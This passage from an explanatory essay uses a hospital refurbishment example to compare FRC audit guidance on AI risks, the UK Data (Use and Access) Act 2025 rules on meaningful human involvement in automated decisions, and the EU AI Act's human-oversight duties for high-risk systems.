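Auditing is a useful comparison because an audit firm puts its name to an opinion that outsiders rely on. The FRC divides the risks of using AI in an audit into three groups. The tool's output may be deficient, a person may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may allow an approach that breaches auditing standards even when the tool and the auditor do what the firm intended.

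On a project, these risks would usually fall to different people. The tool owner and the vendor deal with deficient output, such as a forecast that omits an order. The project manager deals with misuse. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool summarises only the parts of some contracts about leases, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts. A manager could make the same mistake with a list of late deliveries that covers only one supplier. The sponsor and the board answer for the method, for example if they let an agent reschedule work on the oxygen supply. Project teams can easily overlook this last risk, because everyone in the team may have followed the rules.

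The FRC also links how much an auditor needs to review to the firm's testing and training. Audit firms often certify a tool for a particular use before staff rely on it. If testing shows consistently good output and the firm has trained its staff, a less extensive review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing gives the firm less confidence, so the review may have to be more extensive. Auditors and project managers both need to know what the firm has already tested before they can sensibly decide how much to check.

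One of the FRC's reasons for controlling a tool's use more tightly is that review may not reliably identify its faults. The firm then has to change how people use the tool rather than simply expect more of the reviewer. The hospital could adopt the same rule. If a test with planted errors shows that the project manager misses most wrong dates, the hospital should restrict the agent's permissions.

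The comparison is limited because auditors work under binding standards and a regulator, while most project managers have neither. The FRC's guidance also covers only audit quality, not other risks such as the cost of the technology or the loss of staff expertise.

The FRC itself used AI to convert the guidance from a PDF into a web page. The page warns that no human has verified the conversion and directs readers to the original PDF for the official version. This is reasonable because readers can consult a reliable copy, whereas a contractor who receives a wrong date from the hospital has no official version to check it against.

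### What "meaningful human involvement" decides in UK law

The phrase "meaningful human involvement" comes from the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 80 amended the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, replacing its rules on automated decisions about people with new Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person concerned. When a decision meets both tests and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to have safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

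Most project decisions fall outside these rules because they aren't about a person. *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, by the law firm Wiggin, lists a decision about a person as the first condition for the rules to apply. A cost forecast, a change to a plasterboard order and a new date for a contracting company don't meet that condition. A new start time for one worker might, but it would rarely be significant.

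The answer could change if the agent scored site workers on past performance and dropped the lowest scorers from the next stage. Losing that work could well be significant. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass* reports that the ICO's draft guidance lists effects on a person's employment and finances among the signs of significance. A self-employed electrician might have a similar claim if the agent's schedule left him without work for a month.

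APM reads the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 more broadly. APM describes meaningful human involvement as a statutory duty for AI-assisted decisions that significantly affect individuals, with a competent person required to review the AI's output before the decision. The Act contains no such general duty. An organisation may take a significant decision without human involvement if it provides the safeguards and complies with the rest of data protection law.

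The limits are tighter for special category data, which includes health information. Suppose the agent used a worker's record of back injuries to take him off the site. If no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, the hospital would need his explicit consent to use the data. Without that consent, the decision would have to be necessary for a contract with him, or required or authorised by law, and the hospital would also have to meet a separate test of substantial public interest.

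For other data, Parliament relaxed the law. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the clause removed people's right not to have computers take significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision used special category data. The group was campaigning against the change, but the text Parliament passed supports its reading more than APM's. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, similarly describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

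APM's warning about rubber stamps is better supported. A board member who approves an AI recommendation about a person without looking at the evidence has probably not been meaningfully involved. The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament didn't apply that test to ordinary employers, which suggests that their decisions need more human involvement than an unused chance to object.

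If a person only rubber-stamps what the AI decides, the decision counts as solely automated. That isn't automatically a breach, but the hospital then needs the safeguards for such decisions. It may not have them, because it believed a person had made the decision.

This mistake may be common. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* was not an audit, so the findings don't show how often the mistake occurs.

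APM also claims that a sign-off won't meet the statutory standard unless the record shows the basis for it. Section 80 has no rule about records, but Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* reports that the ICO's draft guidance emphasises clear records of how and when humans were involved. A hospital with no record would struggle to prove that anyone had considered the decision, so APM's advice is still sensible.

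LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that many decisions that fall outside these articles will still be subject to human review and transparency obligations under wider data protection law or other public sector frameworks. A public hospital would have to check which of these obligations apply.

The details may also change. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) reports that the ICO plans to publish guidance on agentic AI in spring 2027. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, that code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

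### When the EU AI Act applies

A hospital in Dublin that ran the same refurbishment would come under the EU AI Act. The Act's main duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most AI that helps to run a project isn't high-risk. The most likely exception is the employment entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* quotes this entry as covering AI intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The entry also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

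An agent that moves the electricians because a room is free isn't allocating work in this way, but one that gives urgent jobs to whichever workers finished fastest last month probably is. A single new feature could turn the first agent into the second, so the tool owner should check every update for such features.

Adding a human approver doesn't take a tool out of the EU's high-risk category, where human oversight is already one of the legal requirements. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement affects classification only as evidence of the kind of task the system performs. It might help to show that the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. In the UK, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on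 automated decisions.

The Act divides that oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The Article also names automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

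The official text in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds several duties that a project would have to plan for. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

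Article 26 addresses Elish's concern fairly directly, at least for high-risk systems. It requires the hospital, as deployer, to give the overseer authority and support. A hospital that gave its project manager one hour to do four hours of approvals would find it hard to show that it had supported her.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The date for high-risk systems in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). APM's article uses the old date. Deployers already have a lighter duty to support their staff's AI literacy, which isn't limited to high-risk systems.

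Neither Article determines who pays the electricians' £1,000. The European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 but later withdrew it, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* reports that no replacement has been proposed. The Dublin hospital's liability for a wrong notice would depend mainly on its contract with the electricians and on Irish law.
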